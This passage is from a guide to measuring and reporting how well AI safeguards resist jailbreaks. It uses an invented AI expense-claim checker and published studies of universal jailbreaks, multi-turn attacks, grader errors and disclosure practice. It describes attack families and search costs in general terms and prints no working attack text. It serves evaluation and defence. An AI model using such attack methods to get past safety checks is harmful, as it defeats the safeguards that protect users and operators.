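In the last row, the best setting alone suggests a fairly safe model, yet some setting worked on 43 of the 100 requests.

Both measures depend on which settings the tester includes. Adding useless settings lowers the mean and so raises VSM, even though the attack hasn't changed. Adding settings can never lower Union Coverage, and trying 36 settings also means making 36 attempts at each request. Some of the increase from 17% to 43% may therefore come from repetition alone. Submitting each request 36 times with the best setting would show how much.

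This example applies the measures to the expense bank, assuming that every seed has the same eight variants and that the 12 successful cases are four variants of each of the three seeds. If one variant works on all three, the best rate is 5%, the mean is 2.5% and VSM is 0.5. Union Coverage is also 5%, because the other variants don't succeed on any expense where the best one fails. If the 12 successes had come from 12 different seeds, Union Coverage would be 20%, and fixing any one variant would leave most of those expenses vulnerable.

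### A change of grader

The grader can affect the result as much as the number of attempts can. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old, small model. They collected 100 answers to each request and counted it as a success if the grader accepted any of them. A keyword grader, which accepts every answer without a stock refusal phrase, gave a success rate of 100%. A trained classifier gave 80%, and a language model that followed written scoring instructions gave 50%. With one answer per request, all three graders gave 0%.

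Some of the answers that avoided the refusal phrases were incoherent. An informal manual review found a success rate of about 42%, closer to the language model's 50% than to the keyword grader's figure, but nobody validated the language model as a grader for this task. The two graders differed even more on attacks that translate the request into a less common language, with the keyword grader counting 96.0% of them as successes and the language model 2.7%. On one of the target models, 31 of the 50 answers selected for grading only translated the request back into English.

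More attempts also make a grader's false positives more damaging. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers, independently each time, it has a 39% chance of accepting at least one of fifty failures and a 63% chance of accepting at least one of a hundred. A grader that rarely errs on single answers can therefore badly inflate the success rate when one accepted answer is enough to count as a success. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including the step that picks the best answer.

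### Correcting for grader errors

For single attempts, the tester can correct the rate if the grader's errors are known. Let a be the true success rate. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that the grader recognises. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate, m, then has the expected value

m = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

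The first term covers real successes and the second covers failures that look like successes. Solving for a gives

a = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Chouldechova and colleagues use the first equation to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. Attacks succeed on each system half the time, and the grader is right on 80% of the answers from each. But it makes different kinds of error on the two systems. The published figures imply these rates:

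| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Grader's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected measured rate | 46% | 60% |

A buyer would probably choose System A, although attacks succeed equally often on both systems. Testing more cases wouldn't correct this, because the measured rates would only get closer to 46% and 60%.

Something similar has happened with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results in which a rule-based grader gave one attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a grader based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order. The tester should therefore measure the grader's errors separately for each system and each type of attack. For instance, an attack that provokes rambling answers may produce more false positives than one that provokes plain refusals.

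An expense test needs this correction less often. The log shows which claims passed, and adjudicators have already judged every case in the bank. But automated search can make 16,000 submissions, and the company may want a program to decide which of the passing claims still break a rule. Suppose that this program recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 2% of all other submissions as successes. If the measured rate is 2.5%, the corrected rate is

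(0.025 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) ≈ 0.6%,

so most of the apparent successes are errors. At 2.5%, there would be 400 apparent successes, which an adjudicator could read in about 13 hours at two minutes each. Reading them would be better than relying on the formula, because a small error in the assumed 2% would change the corrected rate a lot. If the FPR were really 1%, the answer would be 1.7%.

### FAR.AI's grader

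Timm and colleagues' study for FAR.AI is a useful case because it includes the grader's error rates. The grader combines three scores from GPT-5.4 mini, for how fully an answer complies, how relevant it is, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. An answer counts as a success only if it reaches the threshold on all three, which tends to prevent false positives but cause more misses. Five members of FAR.AI's own testing team labelled 600 attempts. Measured against their final labels, the grader counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes.

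These errors matter because an attack had to succeed on at least 75% of the goals in a subject area to count as universal. An attack that truly works on 90% of goals would have an expected measured rate of

0.764 × 0.90 + 0.023 × 0.10 ≈ 69%,

which is below the bar. By the same formula, an attack would need a true rate of 98% to reach an expected 75%. The number of universal attacks in the report is therefore probably too low. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some, but argue that this doesn't change the comparison between models.

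The 23.6% is itself uncertain, partly because of how the sample was chosen. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the sample was 400 attempts, balanced between those the grader had marked as successes and as failures. Of the 194 marked as successes, 188 were real, but 58 of the 206 marked as failures (28%) were also successes.

If the grader marked only 10% of all attempts as successes, this sample would contain far too few graded failures. Among 1,000 such attempts, about 97 of the 100 graded successes and about 253 of the 900 graded failures would be real successes. The grader would then have missed 72% of the real successes, not 23.6%. The tester should therefore weight each group by its share of all attempts.

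The earlier correction assumed that the grader misses 23.6% of successes for every attack. If we instead assume that 28% of graded failures are real successes for every attack, an attack measured at 69% would truly work on about 76% of goals, rather than 90%. Both rates are above the bar, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that the grader misses some universal attacks.

The labels can also be wrong. Timm and colleagues gave a second, blind reading only to the 84 attempts on which the grader and the first labeller had disagreed, which reduced the miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. They didn't recheck the other 516 attempts, though the grader and the labeller may both have been wrong about some of them. Because the review covered only disagreements, it could improve the grader's score but not worsen it.

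The comparison between models has a larger gap, because the grader's miss rate can't be computed for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The miss rate is the share of successes that the grader misses, and the researchers' final labels for 200 random attempts on these models included no successes. Labellers had first marked five GPT-5.5 answers as successes, all of which the grader had missed, but all five were reclassified as failures on the second reading. The sample also did not include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the newer models for which the study found no universal attacks. The similar miss rates for Grok 4.3 and Gemini, 23.0% and 24.7%, are therefore weak support for the claim that grader errors leave the ranking intact.

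But the 200 labels are also some evidence that the older models really were robust. People found no successes in 100 random attempts on each model, a result that doesn't depend on the grader. A sample of that size covers typical attempts, but it could easily miss a rare attack that works reliably.

### Intervals and clustered cases

Even with a perfect grader, a rate from a limited number of cases is uncertain. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate. For an observed rate p̂ in n cases, it is

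[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, prefer it to the simpler p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) because that formula works badly near 0 and 1. If no attack succeeds, the simple interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean that the tester is certain after any number of cases.

Suppose that all 12 false passes in the expense example fall under Rule 8. The tester can then compute four intervals from the same run:

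| What the tester counts | Successes | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacked cases | 12 of 480 | 2.5% | 1.4% to 4.3% |
| All seeds | 3 of 60 | 5% | 1.7% to 13.7% |
| Attacked cases under Rule 8 | 12 of 40 | 30% | 18% to 45% |
| Rule 8 seeds | 3 of 5 | 60% | 23% to 88% |

The interval for all attacked cases is too narrow because the formula treats the 480 cases as independent. They come in clusters of eight variants per seed, and a checker that misses one variant is more likely to miss the others.

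Survey statisticians handle such clusters with the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of cases per cluster (here 8) and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. If three seeds each fail on four variants and the other 57 never fail, ρ is about 0.41 and the design effect is about 3.9. The 480 cases then carry about as much information as 123 independent ones, and the interval for the 2.5% failure rate widens to 0.9% to 7.0%. With only three failing seeds, the estimate of ρ is rough, so the seed-level interval is easier to defend.

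Published intervals can have the same flaw. Pratap and colleagues give a range of 27.0% to 37.8% for how often a defence missed one type of attack. The range is based on 283 records from tests of 100 prompts on six models at three settings of the defence. The overall success rate was identical at all three settings. If individual results hardly changed either, there were only about 94 independent results, and the range should be about 24% to 42%.

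The Rule 8 figures are the most useful for the company because they show where to look. The company could not tell from an overall rate of 2.5% that one rule fails on 30% of its attacked cases. But the tester should be careful about singling out the worst rule after seeing the results. If twelve independent false passes fell at random across twelve rules, at least one rule would get three or more about two times in three. Three under a single rule could therefore easily be chance, but twelve is far too many for chance to be a plausible explanation.

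Rule 8 may also have had harder seeds. Chouldechova and colleagues raise this objection to comparisons between types of harm, because nobody has calibrated the test prompts to be equally hard. The 30% is a good reason to examine how the checker applies Rule 8, but it doesn't prove that Rule 8 is the checker's weakest rule on real claims.

Suppose a new version of the checker blocks all the variants of two of the three failing seeds and lets nothing new through. False passes fall from 12 to 4, but only two seeds changed. If each had been equally likely to improve or worsen, both would have improved a quarter of the time. The company needs more Rule 8 seeds before it can say the new version is better.

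### What zero successes prove

If the true success rate is r, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 300 trials with no successful attacks, the bound is 1%, because if attacks succeeded 1% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 300 trials. Zero successes in 300 trials therefore don't show that attacks never work.

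Clustering weakens the bound further. If all 480 attacked cases were independent, zero false passes would put the rate below about 0.6%. If the eight variants of a seed always pass or fail together, there are only 60 independent trials, and the bound is about 5%. For a single rule with five seeds, the bound is 45%, so a company could see no failures under Rule 8 and still have a checker that fails on two in five of the expenses that Rule 8 forbids.

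The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test, so it can't predict how often other kinds of attack will succeed. Four of the six models that Pratap and colleagues tested refused all 100 single-message attacks, which gives a Wilson interval of 0% to 3.7% for each model's attack success rate. When the attackers spread their requests over four messages, they succeeded against the same four models between 5% and 76% of the time, even with a monitor watching the conversation.

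### Cost to the first success

A success rate doesn't show how much an attacker must spend. Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of finding one universal attack on a model. They imagine an attacker who picks variants at random and first tries each on eight goals. If at least four attempts succeed, the attacker tests the variant on up to 103 goals and accepts it if it works on 75% of them. The number 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. With that many goals, a statistical test for a success rate above 75% has a 5% chance of a false positive if the true rate is 75%, and an 80% chance of a correct positive if the true rate is 85%. Such a test would require success on about 82% of the goals, so the attacker's 75% threshold is more lenient.

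The estimated cost is the price of an attempt, multiplied by the average number of attempts per variant and by the number of variants the attacker expects to try. A further factor adjusts for near-duplicates. If ten successful variants all rely on one technique, the model has fewer distinct weaknesses than if each relies on a different technique, so the factor raises the estimated cost of finding a distinct weakness. The table gives the results for random search.

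| Subject area | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | > $14,200 | > $14,200 |
| Biological | > $14,200 | > $14,200 | > $14,200 | > $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | > $14,200 | > $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | > $14,200 | > $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | > $14,200 | > $14,200 |

The dollar amounts depend heavily on the attacker's procedure. Without the first eight-goal screen, the chemical figure for Grok 4.5 would be $719 instead of $102. The models ranked in the same order under every procedure Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

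The formula would give an infinite cost where the search found no universal attack, so Timm and colleagues use the rule of three instead. They assume the search could have missed up to about three universal variants by chance, and compute the cost from that number. If a universal attack exists, they are 95% confident that finding it would cost at least $14,200. The bound is the same for every model and area where the search found nothing, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to attack. It may also be too high, because the variants all draw on the same 67 techniques and so are not independent.

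A skilled attacker wouldn't search at random. On Grok 4.5, the expert-built variants were universal about twelve times as often as the random ones, so an attacker with that expertise would need to try about a twelfth as many variants. The costs also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are therefore more useful for comparing models under one method of attack than for estimating what a real attacker would pay.

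For the expense checker, the tester can compute a simpler figure. Automated search may use up to 800 submissions per goal at two cents each, or $16. Suppose that it succeeds on 6 of the 20 goals, after 200 submissions on average, and uses the full budget on the other 14. The total cost is

6 × $4 + 14 × $16 = $248,

or about $41 per success. Averaging only the successful searches would give $4, which ignores the money spent on the goals that failed. The 14 failures also have lower bounds of their own. All the tester knows about each is that this search needed more than $16.

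If five human testers work sixty hours each, 300 hours in total, and find nothing, the rule of three gives a lower bound on the average time to a success. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, that average is probably at least 300 / 3 = 100 hours, or $4,000 at $40 an hour. This is more than the $2,400 a year that the threat model assumed an employee could gain. But the chance of success may well rise as a person learns how the checker behaves. The test would then provide little evidence about an employee who keeps trying for 100 hours, because none of the testers worked for longer than sixty.

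## Reporting and reading a robustness claim

If five people each attack the expense checker for sixty hours and get nothing through, the company could report exactly that, or it could announce only that the checker is secure. Readers would learn very different things from these two statements. A standard report form makes it harder to publish only the second, because it specifies in advance which facts the tester must publish.

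AI developers already have a similar form for another purpose. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemistry and biology. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with STREAM. Each developer published useful details that the others left out.

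STREAM covers what a model can do, so a rule-checker needs its own form:

| Field | What to enter | What a reader could wrongly assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| System and settings | Model version, prompt, reasoning level, thresholds; checker alone or full system | The result holds for every product with that name |
| Rules | Policy text and its date | The result holds for today's policy |
| Threat model | Attacker's goal, access, knowledge, budget and limits; definition of success | The checker withstood whichever attacker the reader has in mind |
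| Attack families | Families tried, with the number of cases in each; families left out | The test covered every kind of attack |
| Origin of the bank | Who wrote the cases, when and from what; whether developers had seen them | The cases were new to the checker and resemble real claims |
| Attempts per goal | Number of submissions; whether later ones used earlier verdicts | A one-attempt rate applies to someone who keeps trying |
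| Grader | Who or what judged success; error rates; disputed cases | The tester counted every real success and nothing else |
| Baseline | Pass rate of unaltered violations, with equal attempts | The attacks caused all the passes |
| False passes and false blocks | Both rates, side by side | A checker that blocks nearly everything is a good one |
| Results by rule and by family | Successes, cases and intervals for each | The overall rate applies to every rule |
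| Worst case | Highest rate for any rule or attack; largest sum paid | No attack does much better than the average |
| Testers and funding | Who ran the test, who paid, who could stop publication | The testers had nothing to gain from the result |
| Date and expiry | Dates of testing; when the result lapses | An old result describes the present system |

Settings can matter more than the choice of product. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), attacks over several messages succeeded 88% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, which is the default. Turning reasoning on roughly halved that rate. Cisco's researchers found no such difference reported in any public benchmark or model card.

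Their tests also show why a report should list the attack families it leaves out. Anthropic's models did best against single-message attacks, which succeeded at rates in the low single digits, but attacks over longer conversations succeeded 11% to 16% of the time. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high attack success rate for single messages but the lowest of all 15 models for conversations, about 8%. A buyer who saw only one of the two tests could easily choose a different model depending on which one it was.

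*Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that AI developers should publish results with safeguards and a baseline without them, since a model may seem safe only because it can't yet do much harm. Its safeguards might then fail on a more capable successor.

Readers may overlook one error rate even when a report gives both. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test of chatbot safeguards, pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one. Its leaderboard ranks models by how much harmful content they produce and puts the score for refusing harmless requests in parentheses, so an overcautious model can still rank first. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a biology test that also measures both kinds of error.

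Gray Swan (2026) sets a useful example on funding. The company tests models privately for AI developers, but it pays for its public tests itself, keeps editorial control and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. It also developed 12 of its 17 public benchmarks with the chip maker NVIDIA. Readers should know about that collaboration, although it doesn't make the results wrong.

### Four strengths of claim

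A completed form does not settle how much the tester may conclude. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) separates what an evaluation examines from what its findings can establish. The possible conclusions about a rule-checker range from modest to very ambitious.

To claim that "the checker blocked these cases", a tester needs a frozen version of the checker, a log of every submission, reference answers and compliant controls. The claim applies to the cases in the bank and, if the tester sampled them fairly, to others like them.

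To claim that the checker "resisted this search at this budget", the tester also has to describe the search program, the feedback it received and the number of submissions it made. The tester should give some evidence that the program can succeed, for example from a run against an older or deliberately weakened checker. If the program can't break that checker either, the original result probably reflects a bad search.

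A report that claims "no success found by these people in these hours" must state how many testers there were, their skills and pay, what they knew about the system, and how many hours each of them worked. The hours per tester matter because three hundred people working one hour each are a poor substitute for five people working sixty, even though the total is the same. The more modest claims are still needed, because testers may never try some of the dull attacks in the bank.

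To show that the checker cannot be broken, a proof would have to cover every expense claim an attacker could write. Tests can't provide that proof, because a tester can submit only some of the practically unlimited possible claims. Small parts of the system can feasibly be proved correct. If ordinary software compares the amount with $75, a programmer can prove that the comparison is always right. But nobody knows how to prove that a language model will always recognise a false business purpose.

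Experience also counts against the claim. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that every leading system remained breakable. But breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The time an attack takes is therefore much more informative than the fact that it succeeded.

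### The claim for Constitutional Classifiers++

The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* cites over 1,700 hours of human testing and claims that "no attack on this system successfully elicited responses to all eight target queries" in detail comparable to an undefended model. This is a claim about what certain people found in certain hours, and each phrase limits it:

- **"Over 1,700 hours"** is an estimate from usage logs, added up over all testers. It doesn't show how long the most persistent person worked. The 30 hours that the one serious finding took probably come from a different clock, since testers reported their own development times.
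- **"No attack"** covers only what the participants in Anthropic's bounty programme tried, and outside experts did break the previous version.
- **"This system"** guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and relies partly on that model's internal activity. Moving it to another model would change the checker as well.
- **"All eight"** sets a high bar for the attacker. A footnote defines a universal attack as one that works consistently on a majority of questions. The serious finding got answers to more than five of the eight, so it appears to meet that definition. Six out of eight is also 75%, the share that FAR.AI requires.
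- **"Comparable in detail"** means at least half the score of an unprotected model, according to a language model that applied a marking scheme. An attack that reached this level on seven questions and 45% on the eighth would leave the claim intact.

The refusal rate needs similar care, because most of its apparent fall comes from the choice of baseline. The paper compares the new system's 0.05% with the 0.38% that an earlier paper reported for the first generation. But Anthropic's later implementation of the first-generation design refused 0.073% of real queries, and two intermediate versions refused 0.038% and 0.036%. The new system does take far less compute to run than any of these.

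Anthropic built the system, ran the test and paid the testers. The paper thanks the British and American government institutes and FAR.AI for attacking "various versions", but that is weaker evidence than an independent test of this version.

### The claim for FAR.AI's leaderboard

In their technical report, Timm and colleagues state that their tests found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The publicity makes stronger claims. According to the press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the two models "did not fail once", and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* claims that they "held against every attack we ran".

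Under the study's 75% threshold, a model could have answered 53 of the 72 harmful requests in a subject area without "failing". Many readers will instead take "did not fail once" to mean that neither model gave a single harmful answer. Timm and colleagues also write that expert guidance raised the average attack success rate for every model, which would mean that neither model stayed at zero, although a caption restricts the statement to the susceptible models.

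"Every attack we ran" refers to the study's 1,500 static variants, so the result supports only the most modest kind of claim, "blocked these cases". Five days after the press release, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive. The technical report is consistent with this because it never ruled out other attacks, but the jailbreak would surprise anyone who had relied on the press release.

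The press release also calls the testing conditions "identical", but Timm and colleagues screened the two strongest models at a medium reasoning level and the others at higher levels. They expect less reasoning to make a model easier to break, so the difference probably worked against the two strongest models. The press release puts the cost of breaking these two "above $14,200 and rising". The technical report supports that figure only for a random search with FAR.AI's own tools, and it gives no evidence that the cost is rising.

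The findings against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are firmer, because a successful attack is enough to show a weakness. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told WIRED that the results are not "a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security", since jailbreaks differ in severity. He has an interest in playing down a bad score, but he is right that the count doesn't measure severity. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

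### Two reports on the expense checker

The vendor of the expense checker might advertise a test like this:

> Experts attacked our AI expense checker 2,400 times, and it blocked 99% of the attacks. The test covered all twelve rules and every major type of attack. Companies can be confident that the checker stops expense fraud.

The numbers could be perfectly true. In the earlier example, only 24 of the 2,400 submissions passed. A more useful paragraph about the same test would read:

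> In September 2026, the company's audit department tested version 4.2 of the checker, at default settings, with the twelve-rule policy of 1 July. The assumed attacker was one employee who knows the rules, learns which rules a blocked claim breaks, and may submit each expense five times. Auditors wrote the cases, and the vendor had not seen them. Of 480 altered violations, 12 passed at least once (2.5%). These came from 3 of the 60 original claims (5%; 95% interval 1.7% to 13.7%). All 12 were among the 40 altered claims that broke Rule 8. Nine used disguise and three used distraction. None of the 60 unaltered violations passed in five submissions. The checker wrongly blocked 31 of 480 altered compliant claims on first submission (6.5%), 22 of them with foreign receipts. Two adjudicators confirmed every success without seeing the verdicts. With up to 800 submissions per expense, far more than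 an employee gets, automated search succeeded on 6 of 20 goals. Five people, working sixty hours each, got two expenses paid. The company paid for the test, which left out collusion, text planted by suppliers and invented clients. The result expires on 31 March 2027, or earlier if the model, the policy or the feedback to claimants changes.

The second paragraph is about five times as long and much less flattering, but a finance director can learn from it that Rule 8 and the handling of foreign receipts need fixing. The first paragraph only encourages a purchase. The exclusions also matter, because an employee who invents a client commits expense fraud, and the test provides no evidence for the vendor's claim that the checker would stop it.

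### Proposals for common standards

A company comparing vendors would want them all to use the same form and the same tests. Three proposals for AI safeguards partly meet this need, though each has a different purpose.

Under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published with their results, a model should resist well-known attack techniques, alone and combined, in five dangerous subject areas. A model that fails has a weakness that other developers have already addressed with publicly described methods, so the standard is useful for rejecting a product. It is not useful for approving one, because version 1.0 includes only static attacks and a model that passes may still be insecure. The test also uses only harmful goals, so a model that refused every request would pass.

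*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations, including on what developers should report. Developers would publish results on shared benchmarks for each type of biological risk, along with how often their safeguards block harmless prompts. They would also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs after a bypass. Requirements would get stricter as models become more capable, and vetted scientists would get wider access.

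GovAI also wants a separate report for each major deployment, because one model may have different safeguards on different platforms. A leaderboard with one row per model doesn't show these differences.

The GovAI report has not been formally peer reviewed, and it describes its own recommendations as incomplete. It covers access controls and monitoring after release only in a preliminary framework. The report also sketches a way to combine all the results into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. These levels would make comparison easy, but they could hide one weak safeguard among several strong ones.

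A draft framework from Anthropic rates the severity of a jailbreak after someone has found it. Four scores measure how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. Their sum gives a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

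A severity rating needs a date as much as a success rate does, because a jailbreak's severity depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak today is rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

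The draft covers only cyberattacks, and it rates individual findings, so it can't show how hard the next one will be to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since proposed a similar scale for use across companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale scores four qualities from 0 to 3. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on version 1.0 before then.

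The expense company could borrow from all three proposals. It could require vendors to pass a fixed set of old attacks, ask for a report on the exact configuration it will use, and rate each successful attack by how much money it brings in and how easily colleagues could copy it.

### How much to disclose

None of these standards settles how much a tester should publish about the attacks. If the tester publishes the full text, other people can check whether the attacks worked and whether the altered claims still broke a rule, but dishonest employees can also copy it. If the tester withholds the text, readers have to take the result on trust.

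Secrecy can also serve the developer. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of a longer internal document, which Anthropic says has more detail on company secrets, information that could help attackers, and unfinished analyses. Only the second of these concerns public safety, and a reader can't tell which reason applies to a given omission. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the methods and results of many biorisk evaluations are very opaque. Epoch AI doubts that the wish to keep dangerous information private fully explains this.

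Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed is dangerous, but they object to secrecy without an end date. Anthropic's bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks requires participants to get consent before disclosing a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Developers also grade the findings themselves, often against unpublished criteria, and a severe finding embarrasses them. Both authors have a stake in this, since Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. He sent one to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

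They propose private reporting followed by delayed release. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. A clearinghouse would notify every affected developer, grade the finding and coordinate publication. CERT/CC, a coordination centre for software flaws, has worked in much the same way since 1988. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, sends reports about AI into the same process.

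Google argues that such programmes don't suit jailbreaks, because fixing them requires long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If fixes usually take a year, a disclosure deadline of a few months would expose systems that are still vulnerable. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 shows that a more open arrangement is at least possible. The programme pays nothing, but anyone may report without a confidentiality agreement and publish once the timing is agreed.

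Another compromise is an independent re-run, in which the original tester privately gives the attacks to a second tester, who repeats them and publishes the result without the attack text. SecureBio has a related arrangement for its private biology tests. It withholds the solutions and scoring details from developers, gives them only overall statistics, and publishes its own reports where it considers disclosure appropriate. Developers then can't tune their models to particular tasks, but readers have to trust SecureBio.

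If an outside auditor runs the expense checker's private cases, the contract should allow the auditor to publish a disagreement. The company could publish the attack families and the results for each rule immediately, and keep the successful claims confidential until it has fixed the weakness. It should set a deadline for the fix, or it may be tempted to leave the weakness in place and the report unpublished.

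### When to test again

Robustness claims can go out of date quickly. In February 2025, Anthropic announced that a prototype of its first classifiers had withstood thousands of hours of human testing for universal jailbreaks. Less than a year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in a system of the same basic design, including four that let attackers get answers to all eight questions. The first claim may have been accurate for the testers and version involved, but by then it was a poor guide to how well the design would resist attack.

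The company should therefore decide in advance which events end the validity of a result:

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A rule changes | New reference answers and all cases for that rule, plus any rule that refers to it |
| The model, prompt, reasoning level or threshold changes | The whole bank, then new search and human testing |
| Someone discovers a new attack family | New cases for every rule it could affect |
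| Claimants get more attempts or more detailed feedback | The threat model, then search within the new limits |
| The receipt reader or payment software changes | The full system |
| Private cases leak | Replacement cases |
| A real attack succeeds | That attack and close variants, after finding out why the test missed it |
| The expiry date passes | The whole test |

A new attack family means the report no longer covers every known kind of attack, but it doesn't invalidate the old figures for disguise or splitting.

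If an outside supplier runs the model, the company may not know that it has changed. Running fifty fixed cases five times each would cost $5 a week at two cents per verdict. If more verdicts change than the checker's usual inconsistency would explain, the company should ask the supplier what has changed and run the whole bank again.
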